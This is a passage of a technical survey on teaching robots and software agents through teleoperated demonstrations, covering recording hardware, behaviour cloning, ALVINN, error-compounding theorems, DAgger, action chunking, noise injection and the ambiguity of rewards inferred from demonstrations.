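# Teaching agents by teleoperated expert demonstration: what it can specify and what it costs

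## How a person's control of an agent becomes its learned behaviour

In teleoperation, a person, called the operator, controls a machine through a separate device, such as a joystick, a headset or a second robot arm. To teach a robot this way, the operator steers it through a task while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the commands it receives. A learning algorithm then fits a rule, called a policy, to the recordings, and the robot uses the policy to attempt the task alone. Researchers call each recorded run a demonstration and the approach imitation learning or learning from demonstration. Software agents can learn the same way from a person using a keyboard and mouse.

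Demonstration is attractive because people can show many things they cannot write down. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, start from an expert who can do a task but does not know how to program a machine to do it. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, write that demonstration makes most sense when nobody can script the ideal behaviour or define it through a known reward function, which is a numerical score for what the agent should achieve. For example, most adults can fold a shirt, but finding a formula that turns camera pixels into a score for "well folded" would take research.

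### What the computer records

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed system called ALOHA. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy their joint angles and do the task. Fifty times a second, the computer records an observation and an action. The observation is the followers' joint positions plus images from four webcams (one on each wrist, one in front, one on top). The action is the leaders' joint positions, which come to 14 numbers because each arm has six joints and a gripper.

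Although the followers touch the objects, the leaders' positions are stored as the action because they capture how much force the operator wants to apply. A low-level controller in each motor pushes the follower towards the leader's position, and it pushes harder the further apart the two are. When the operator presses a battery into a tight slot, the follower stops against the plastic while the leader keeps going, and the gap between them makes the follower push. A policy that learned from the followers' positions alone would command the arm to stay where it already is, without the force needed to insert the battery.

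Other systems record different observations and actions. In *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation*, Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues recorded a PR2 robot at 10 steps a second. Each observation contained a small colour image, a matching depth image and the recent positions of three points on the robot's hand. Each action specified the hand's linear and angular velocity and whether the gripper should open or close. They left the arm's seven joint angles out of the observation because the operator could control only the hand's position and orientation.

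### Control devices

The main technical difference between devices is whether the operator commands the robot's joints or only its hand. Leader arms usually command the joints. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) says that they keep two arms synchronised, and that they give intuitive, precise control when the leader and the robot arm it controls have the same or nearly the same structure.

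A virtual-reality controller usually commands the robot's hand. The headset system tracks the controller's position and orientation, and software calculates the joint angles that would put the robot's hand there. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, can go wrong. Near a singularity, a posture in which the arm loses a direction of movement, a small motion of the hand can require a very large motion of a joint. Zhao and colleagues found that off-the-shelf solvers failed frequently in the postures their fine tasks needed, which is largely why they chose leader arms. They also liked the leader arms' weight, which slows the operator down and damps small tremors.

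*UniBiDex* (2026), which describes a teleoperation framework for two-handed robots, reports that leader arms are bulky, have a cramped workspace and need to be redesigned for each new robot. Headsets are lighter and more portable, and they suit free-form movement.

The divide is also less strict than it sounds. The robot system in *Pixel* (2026) has leader arms that match the robot's structure, but it does not send their joint angles to the robot as targets. Instead, the leader arms, a VR interface and a wearable system for recording people without a robot all produce the same kind of description of where the hands should go, which a whole-body controller uses to move the robot.

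When a robot has fingers, cameras or gloves track the operator's hand, and software translates the operator's finger positions to the robot's. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) straps a phone to the operator's wrist so that the camera moves with the hand. A fixed camera loses track of the hand when something blocks its view. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) points out that operators tracked by camera never feel the object, so the ways people use contact, such as sliding a coin to the edge of a table before picking it up, tend to be missing from the data.

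A demonstration can specify only what the operator's device transmits. *Compositional Humanoid Manipulation through Isomorphic Teleoperation and Independent Skill Routing* (2026) addresses a case where hand position is not enough. A humanoid holding a large box against its chest uses its forearms, elbows and torso, but VR controllers in the operator's hands transmit little about any of them. The paper's system uses a wearable exoskeleton that transmits the position of each arm joint and has a physical boundary that represents the robot's torso.

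Rayyan and colleagues rate a keyboard as unable to give fine control of a robot arm, and their participants struggled with rotations in particular. An agent that works on a computer, though, uses the keyboard and mouse as its own controls. The recording pairs screen images with key presses, pointer movements and clicks, and the person's movements don't have to be translated into those of a different body.

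### Why not guide the arm by hand, or film a person?

Ravichandar and colleagues sort demonstrations into three kinds, one of which is teleoperation. In another, kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand. The robot's own joint sensors record the motion, so it doesn't need to be translated to the robot's body. People need little training to do this, but the result depends on how smoothly they can move the robot, and the method works poorly for legged robots and robotic hands.

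Zhang and colleagues raised another objection, which is decisive for policies that rely on cameras. Such a policy would learn from images that show the teacher's arms and then have to act on images without them.

In passive observation, the robot, or just a camera, records a person doing the task with their own hands. This is the easiest option for the demonstrator, but the recording contains no robot commands. Someone has to build or learn a mapping from human movements to movements the robot can make, and the mapping gets worse when fingers hide each other or move too fast.

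Teleoperation solves the mapping problem before training starts, because the robot itself performs the task. The stored commands are ones that this robot, with its motors and joint limits, has already carried out. *U-ARM* (2025), a paper on low-cost leader arms, adds that the leader arm physically prevents the operator from making movements the follower arm cannot copy.

Zhang and colleagues showed their operator the scene only through the robot's camera, so the operator could not act on anything the robot was unable to see. An operator standing beside the robot might spot a screw that is hidden from every camera and reach for it. The recording would then pair a reaching motion with an image that doesn't show the screw, and a policy would have no way to learn when to reach.

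### From recordings to a policy

The simplest way to train on such data is behaviour cloning, which treats the operator's action as the right answer to each observation. The standard objective is to choose the policy that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th recorded observation, $a_i$ is the action the operator took at that moment, and $N$ is the number of such pairs in the dataset. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a neural network, has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability it gives to the operator's action given that observation. The sum divided by $N$ is an average over the dataset, and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase it.

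The logarithm heavily penalises a policy for giving the operator's action a very low probability. With natural logarithms, a pair contributes about −0.7 if the policy gives the operator's action a probability of 0.5, and about −4.6 if it gives 0.01.

For continuous actions such as joint positions, the probability becomes a probability density. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the squared distance between the guess and the operator's action. That is why many robotics papers report a squared error and never mention probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used squared and absolute errors for the hand's motion, and the log-probability form for the gripper's open-or-close decision. They also added a penalty for moving in the wrong direction, because they cared more about direction than speed. This preference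 came from the engineers rather than from the operators' demonstrations.

The datasets can look bigger than they are. Take 50 episodes of 20 seconds each, recorded at 20 steps a second:

50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 observation-action pairs

That is under 17 minutes of recording. ALOHA's numbers are similar. Its 50 demonstrations of 12 seconds each take about 10 minutes, and at 50 steps a second they give some 30,000 pairs. But frames a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, and the policy has been trained on at most 50 different starting positions of the cup.

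### In what sense the dataset is the specification

Apart from choices like Zhang and colleagues' direction penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the task. There is no term for "the battery is in the slot" or "don't crack the cup". The recorded pairs therefore take the place of a written specification. They specify in detail what to do in the situations the operator passed through, but not what to do in any others.

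The training objective also gives a fumble the same weight as a perfect grasp. Osa and colleagues warn that recordings include motions that nobody should imitate, and that someone has to cut them out. Pauses can also cause trouble. When an operator stops for a second to think, the camera records a still scene in which the correct action is to stay put. A policy that acts on one frame at a time receives the same input at the start of the pause as at its end, so it may never move again. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by having the policy predict a block of future actions at once, which also leaves fewer separate decisions in which small errors can compound.

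A demonstration records only the operator's movements, not the goal behind them. Suppose that in all 50 episodes the operator puts a mug on a blue coaster at the left edge of the table. The data fit "put it on the coaster", "put it on something blue" and "put it on the left" equally well. The operator knows which one they meant, but the policy will learn whichever one its training happens to favour.

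Inverse reinforcement learning, the other way to use the same data, tries to explain the operator's actions rather than copy them. It looks for a reward function under which those actions would be the best or nearly the best choice. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward, works out how an agent would behave if it maximised that reward, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward to reduce the difference. Once it has a reward, the agent can plan for situations the operator never showed.

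Osa and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot that has to choose its footsteps. A learned reward that scores footholds carries over to a different patch of rocks, at least if the scores are right, whereas a list of copied footsteps is useless there. The method needs more computation because the algorithm must keep solving for good behaviour under each new candidate reward, which takes a simulator, a model of the robot or a lot of time on the real machine. It doesn't solve the mug problem either, because several rewards can explain the same 50 episodes.

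### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

The lack of data outside the operator's path was a problem very early. ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Pomerleau trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of a human's driving. When he considered switching to real driving, he recognised that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

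*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a setup in which a person drove Pomerleau's van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. The network received each camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and learned to output the person's steering direction. This is behaviour cloning with a steering wheel as the control device. Because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contained no images of the van drifting towards the verge and no examples of steering it back.

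Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, considered and rejected having the driver swerve to demonstrate recoveries. The driver would first have to leave the centre of the road, and unless someone switched the learning off at exactly the right moments, the network would learn to swerve off the road as well as back on. The driver would also have to repeat the manoeuvre in many different conditions, which would be slow, and dangerous in traffic.

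So he manufactured the missing data. Software shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, to make it look as though the van were out of position. The steering for these 14 extra images came from geometry. The thesis version picks a target point on the road ahead and calculates the arc that leads there:

$$r = \frac{l^2 + d^2}{2d}$$

where $r$ is the radius of the turn, $l$ is how far ahead the target lies, and $d$ is how far the van would miss it by driving straight on. A van that would miss by 1 metre at a distance of 20 metres should steer along an arc with a radius of about 200 metres. For every frame, then, the driver supplied one steering direction and Pomerleau's formula supplied the other fourteen. The driver had specified how to follow a road and the engineer had specified how to return to it.

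Shifting an image leaves a blank strip along one edge, and the first method of filling it smeared the painted lane lines sideways. The length of the smear happened to match the correct steering direction closely, so the network learned to steer by the smear, which was an easier clue than the road. On a real road there was no smear, and the network drove badly. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 to 2.2 output units, on a scale of 30.

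Shifted images could not help with situations that never occurred during training. According to the later paper *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the van could drive erratically when one appeared.

### The usual pipeline today

Pomerleau could fill the gap because he knew what it looked like and had a formula for the right answer. Nobody has such a formula for kitchen tasks, so the usual approach now is to start with a policy already trained on a very broad collection of data, then train it on demonstrations of the particular task.

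The starting point is a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the mug on the coaster") and outputs robot actions. One common design joins a network pretrained on images and text to a second network that produces the movements. *ULOHA* (2026), a paper on an underwater two-armed robot, cites the model SmolVLA as an example and calls its second part an action expert. Developers first train the whole model on large collections of robot data covering many tasks. Then someone records demonstrations by teleoperating the robot that will do the job, and trains the model further on them. This last step still imitates recorded actions, with the instruction added to the observation, though many of these models use a different loss from the plain log-probability above.

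An instruction partly solves the mug problem because it can name the coaster. Broad pretraining should also help in situations the operator never demonstrated, because the policy can draw on what it learned earlier instead of acting at random. But that earlier learning comes from other people's demonstrations on other robots, which the operator recording the final 50 episodes has probably never seen.

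Rayyan and colleagues note that leading open pretrained models, including Physical Intelligence's π series and Nvidia's GR00T, still need further training on new demonstrations when they move to a new robot. The people who use the robots therefore have to do much of the collecting themselves, and record again whenever the task, the room or the hardware changes.

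## Theorems on how errors grow when a policy copies demonstrations

Without Pomerleau's shifted images, a small steering mistake would have taken the van somewhere its training didn't cover, where a larger mistake was likely. Researchers call this compounding error. The theorems below bound how much worse than the expert a policy can do, given how well it predicts the expert's actions. The "expert policy" is the operator's way of choosing actions, and it is deterministic if it always chooses the same action in the same state.

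### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behaviour cloning worsens with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the van is off the road. Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, on average over the states that the expert visits. Then

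$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's.

The bound follows from assuming that the policy never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full cost from that step on. The first mistake occurs at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which leaves $T-t+1$ steps at full cost. Summing over $t$ gives an expected cost of at most $\varepsilon T^2$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can occur, and the other from the number of steps it can affect.

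With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is

0.01 × 100² = 100

At most 100 steps can be lost on a 100-step task, so the bound guarantees nothing about a policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time. Even if the first mistake ruined the rest of the run, such a policy would lose only about 37 steps on average, partly because 37% of runs would contain no mistake. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$, which means fewer than one mistake per episode on average. A 12-second ALOHA episode has 600 steps, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 1/600.

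Errors do grow quadratically in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite the example of a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training, it receives the correct previous item and makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$. After training, it uses its own previous output instead. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 items, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one during training.

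### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learned policy replace the expert gradually over several rounds of training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then proposed a simpler algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy runs, and the computer records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
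3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation.

If the van drifts towards the verge in step 2, the driver supplies the correct steering in step 3. The dataset therefore includes examples of recovering from drift, which Pomerleau had to create artificially.

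The guarantee for a policy trained this way is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert on the states the policy itself reaches. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task.

The proof starts with the expert acting at all $T$ steps and hands them to the policy one at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most $u$. The average disagreement is $\varepsilon$, so the total increase once the policy acts at every step is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

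The bound is therefore linear only if the expert can recover from mistakes. A driver who finds the van half a metre off centre can straighten up within a few steps, so $u$ is small. With $u = 5$ and the numbers used earlier, the bound falls from 100 to 5. But if the robot drops a glass, no operator can rescue the episode, so $u$ can be close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on the states that policy reaches. Each new policy is the best fit to the data from all earlier rounds. For well-behaved loss functions, the average error of these policies approaches that of the single policy that best fits all the rounds together. At least one of them must therefore do nearly that well on the states it reached. If no available policy can fit both the normal driving and the recoveries, $\varepsilon$ stays large however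 many rounds DAgger runs.

The theorem also requires many rounds, on the order of $uT$ if each round contains unlimited runs and $u^2T^2$ if each contains only a few. With $u = 5$ and $T = 100$, these come to 500 and 250,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which is roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights.

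Step 3 is awkward for a teleoperator, who has to give commands that the robot isn't following. Teams working with real robots often let the operator take control from the policy while it is running instead.

### How many demonstrations a finite problem needs

Both bounds start from an error rate and leave open how many demonstrations it takes to reach it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked how well any algorithm could do with $N$ demonstrations. They assumed a finite set of states and a learner that doesn't know how actions change the state. Each step earns a reward of up to 1. Even with a deterministic expert, there are problems in which every algorithm falls short of the expert's total reward by at least the order of

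$$\frac{|\mathcal S|H^2}{N}$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $H$ is the number of steps, called $T$ above. With 50 states, 10 steps and 1,000 demonstrations this comes to 5, or half of the maximum reward, ignoring the constant. If the task becomes twice as long, keeping the shortfall at 5 takes four times as many demonstrations.

Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate. It goes wrong only in states that the demonstrations missed, so its error rate on the states the expert visits is at most about $|\mathcal S|/N$. Ross and Bagnell's bound then multiplies this error rate by $H^2$.

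To prove that no learner can do better, Rajaraman and colleagues use the same states that the demonstrations missed. A learner that reaches one doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to guess. They construct a problem in which such guesses hurt the learner's performance for the rest of the episode.

The limit holds even if the learner can query the expert during all $N$ episodes, as DAgger does. This is consistent with DAgger's linear bound because the worst case includes problems where recovery is impossible and $u$ is as large as $H$.

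Knowing how actions change the state does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this knowledge. It copies the expert in the states it has data for, and elsewhere it chooses actions that make the overall mix of visited states resemble the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order $|\mathcal S|H^{3/2}/N$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt H$. A good simulator can supply this knowledge.

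The formula is hard to apply to a robot with cameras because it assumes that a demonstration in one state gives no information about similar states. Even ALVINN's 30-by-32-pixel images allow so many states that $|\mathcal S|/N$ would be enormous for any dataset. Neural networks are useful because they apply what they learn from one image to similar ones, so a relevant theorem has to account for this generalisation.

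### Log-loss and the disappearing horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound of that kind. They study behaviour cloning with log-loss, which is the log-probability objective from the previous section with its sign reversed. The algorithm picks from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the expert is deterministic, and the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$. With $n$ demonstrations, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

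$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy and $J$ now stands for expected reward instead of cost. The number of steps doesn't appear.

Suppose an episode earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, there are a million candidate policies, and $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound is then about $140/n$. With 1,400 demonstrations, the policy's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. With 50 demonstrations, as in the ALOHA example, the bound is 2.8, which guarantees nothing.

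The result depends on several conditions:

- **The set $\Pi$ must contain the expert policy.** An operator who reacts to something that no camera shows, like the hidden screw, would break this condition.
- **The total reward must not grow with the length of the task.** If every step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows linearly.
- **The size of $\Pi$ must not grow with the length of the task either.** This roughly holds when one network with shared weights acts at every step. If the policy can use a separate rule for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, and with per-step rewards the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues' limit concerns policies of this second type, so the two results agree.

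The proof avoids the extra factor of $H$ by working with the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions at least once in an episode. Both pass through the same states until their first difference, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, and moving from the expert's states to the policy's adds no error. An episode that contains a difference loses at most $R$. Training with log-loss fits the probabilities of whole episodes, and standard statistical results bound the error of that fit by a multiple of $\ln|\Pi|/n$, however long the episodes are.

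This also weakens the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, easy recovery and per-step rewards in which no algorithm can reduce the shortfall below order $H/n$, even if it can query the expert. Log-loss behaviour cloning already achieves that rate when weights are shared. They acknowledge that DAgger may still help in cases their analysis leaves out, such as when the policy class doesn't contain the expert.

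Human operators are rarely deterministic. For an expert whose actions vary at random, the bound generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With per-step rewards, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case again grows with $H^2$.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with agents trained by reinforcement learning, rather than people, as the experts. The gap between policy and expert didn't grow with the length of the episode.

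### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A robot arm's commands are numbers on a continuous scale. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error of a policy that copies such commands can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that seem easy to control.

By "easy to control" they mean a strong form of stability. Take two runs of the same system with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and commands $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that

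$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

Because $\rho$ is below 1, the effect of any nudge to the state or the commands decays exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this both for the system alone (open-loop stability) and for the system with the expert in control (closed-loop stability).

Their main theorem concerns "simple" policies, which are smooth, act only on the current state, and are either deterministic or have randomness that doesn't depend on the state. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error achievable on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. For some stable problems, every algorithm that returns a simple policy has an error of at least a constant times $1.05^H\varepsilon_n$ when the policy runs for $H$ steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps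 and about 17,000 for 200. The theorem covers any method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning if the learner can't interact with the system.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. After some initial steps, the expert's state moves only along one direction, so the data contain nothing about how the expert would correct a deviation in the other. A policy that copies the expert along the demonstrated direction still has one number to choose, $a$, which sets how it reacts to a deviation in the undemonstrated one. With a parameter in the construction set to 0.5, each step multiplies the deviation by

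- $1.5 + a$ in the first system
- $a - 0.875$ in the second system

The first system's expert uses $a = -1.5$, which removes the deviation at once. In the second system, the same choice multiplies the deviation by −2.375 at every step. No value of $a$ shrinks the deviation in both systems, because the factors by which they multiply it always differ by 2.375 and so can't both lie between −1 and 1.

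A policy that sent no commands would be safe, since both systems are stable when left alone, but it wouldn't copy the expert in the demonstrated direction. The initial deviation comes from ordinary learning error, because some episodes start in a region where the demonstrations determine the expert's curve only to within about $\varepsilon_n$.

The error can grow faster when the system needs the expert to keep it stable, like a pole balanced on its end. Over $H$ steps it can grow like $2^H$, a factor of 1,024 after ten steps, until it reaches its maximum possible value. In the worst case, no algorithm or type of policy can avoid this if it has only the expert's recordings.

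When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on the stable version of the construction, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in actual runs rose. An engineer who tracked only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

With better coverage, plain behaviour cloning has an error bound that grows only linearly with $H$. This holds if the expert keeps the system stable, the demonstrations spread smoothly over the states around the usual path, the policies are smooth, and the training error is small enough.

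### Why the two results are compatible

Foster and colleagues count any difference between two actions as a complete disagreement. This makes sense for choices from a list, such as chess moves, but it also means that turning a robot's wrist by 30.01 degrees counts as a complete disagreement with an operator who turned it by 30.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which an algorithm learns a function from $n$ exact samples. If the function doesn't change too quickly, the algorithm can learn it to within about $1/n$, yet in the worst case its output differs from the true value with probability 1, whatever $n$ is. Foster and colleagues' inequality between episode-level disagreement and lost reward still holds, but for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, no amount of data makes the disagreement small. Rounding the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again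 but adds a rounding error, which can also compound.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a deterministic expert when the policy is trained with squared error. Squared error is the log-loss for Gaussian policies, so $\Pi$ would contain only Gaussian policies, and the expert isn't one. Gaussian policies with smooth means also count as simple in Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem.

The horizon-free bound thus suits an agent that chooses which key to press better than one that sets joint angles. Error can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, but it doesn't always. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' tests had continuous actions, and its error didn't grow with the length of the episode.

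### Chunks of actions and deliberate noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two ways to limit error growth. The first is action chunking, which ALOHA uses. The policy predicts a block of actions and carries out several of them before it looks at the state again.

The theorem assumes that the system is open-loop stable, that the policies don't react too sharply to small changes, and that the chunks are long enough. The total squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, regardless of the number of steps. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and sharpness constants.

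Action chunking works because the exponential growth in error came from the policy reacting to its own errors at every step. During a chunk the policy can't react, and the system's stability shrinks the deviation before the policy next observes the state. The robot therefore has to carry out the chunk, since predicting eight actions and using only the first does not prevent the exponential growth.

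The theorem also requires the predicted actions to be ones that some policy would produce while keeping some simulated system stable. This condition is harder to check, and Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues list it among their limitations because ordinary training doesn't explicitly enforce it.

Robot arms can meet the stability condition when the policy commands positions, because a low-level controller like ALOHA's steadies the arm. In a simulated tool-hanging task with such a controller, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance. Even on an arm, the controller doesn't steady objects that the arm knocks, such as a cup.

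The second method, noise injection, is for systems that may be unstable without the expert. In some demonstrations, the computer adds random noise to the expert's commands before the robot carries them out, but records the commands without the noise. This avoids Pomerleau's objection to deliberate swerving, because the computer causes the swerve and the recording contains only the expert's response to it.

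This theorem requires the system to be stable with the expert in control, and it requires the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy to be smooth. With half of the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the squared deviation is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2} \times \text{(error on the mixed demonstrations)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, which has to stay below a limit set by the smoothness. The growth is now linear in the number of steps. A policy's mistakes reach the system through its commands, so noise in the commands pushes the system in the same directions as the mistakes would. The directions in which errors grow fastest also get the most data. The clean half is necessary because the noise shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on shifted paths would reproduce some of that shift.

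On HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger but needed only one round of data collection, so the expert never had to label the policy's own runs. But the experts in these tests were trained policies that respond to every state immediately. A person reacts a fraction of a second after a push, so the recording would pair the state just after the push with a command that doesn't yet correct it. The theorem doesn't cover that delay. Its smoothness assumption also fails when a gripper touches an object, because forces change abruptly there. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues note that random noise may be undesirable in highly dexterous work.

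### Applying the bounds to a particular robot

The theorems describe worst cases among problems that satisfy their assumptions, so they are useful for ruling out guarantees. If a system is unstable without its operator, for example, a better learning algorithm can't guarantee success from clean demonstrations alone. The engineer has to change the data, learn how the system responds to commands, or show that the task isn't one of the bad cases.

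These theorems are much less useful for predicting whether a given arm will fold a given shirt. Such a prediction would require values for $u$, $\rho$ and the smoothness of the dynamics, which are hard to measure when cloth is involved, and many of the bounds leave out constants. The worst cases can also be unrepresentative. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after a single demonstration in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

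All of these bounds also measure success by comparison with the expert, so a policy that exactly reproduces an operator's bad habits has no shortfall. The bounds don't address whether the demonstrations reveal what the operator was trying to achieve.

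## Formal results on what demonstrations leave undetermined

Suppose an operator teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee from the front of a table to the back. A laptop stands slightly to the right of the direct line, so the shortest safe route is around its left, and the operator takes it every time. The recordings fit both the rule "keep liquid away from electronics" and the rule "keep to the left side of the table". If someone then moves the laptop to the left side, an arm following the first rule will go around it on the right, while an arm following the second will carry the coffee over the laptop.

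This is the same ambiguity as with the mug on the blue coaster. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because both rules predict every command in them.

Several of the formal results concern rewards because inverse reinforcement learning, unlike behaviour cloning, requires choosing an explicit reward function, which makes the ambiguity easier to study.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

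Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

$P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the total future reward the agent can expect from $s'$ if it keeps following $\pi$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

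If every state earns the same reward $c$, every state has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$. The two sides are then always equal, and any policy is optimal, including one that spills the coffee. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the constant reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the engineer, and a reward for keeping left can have a wide margin too.

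Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how an engineer can reshape a reward without changing the best policy. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and the new reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the amount the agent gains on entering a state cancels the amount it loses on leaving. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, the only remaining change is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This change is the same for all routes from $s_0$, so their ranking stays the same.

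For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the arm earn 1 for delivering the cup after passing one waypoint. Give the start a potential of 2, the waypoint 5 and the end 0. The new rewards are

- 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for reaching the waypoint
- 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4 for delivering the cup

The discounted total falls by 2, from 0.9 to 2.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.1. The total for a direct route that skips the waypoint also falls by 2, from 1 to −1. Someone who read the new reward might think the operator disliked delivering coffee, but an agent that maximises it behaves as before. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may alter the best policy unless the engineer knows more about the environment.

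### What unlimited data can't reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between rewards cannot be detected even with infinite data. They group the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity within a group matters only if its rewards lead to different results when the agent uses them, so ambiguity from potential shaping does no harm to an agent that only needs the best policy.

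With a perfect operator, the data identify the best actions in the states the operator visits and very little else. A reward $R'$ fits the demonstrations if some function $\Psi$ satisfies, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb E\big[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality in visited states exactly when $a$ is one of the operator's best actions. $\Psi(s)$ is the highest total the agent could expect from $s$ under $R'$, and $S'$ is the next state, which may be random. In unvisited states, any choice of best action is allowed, so the reward there is almost free. The main restriction is that leaving the visited states must not become more attractive than what the operator did.
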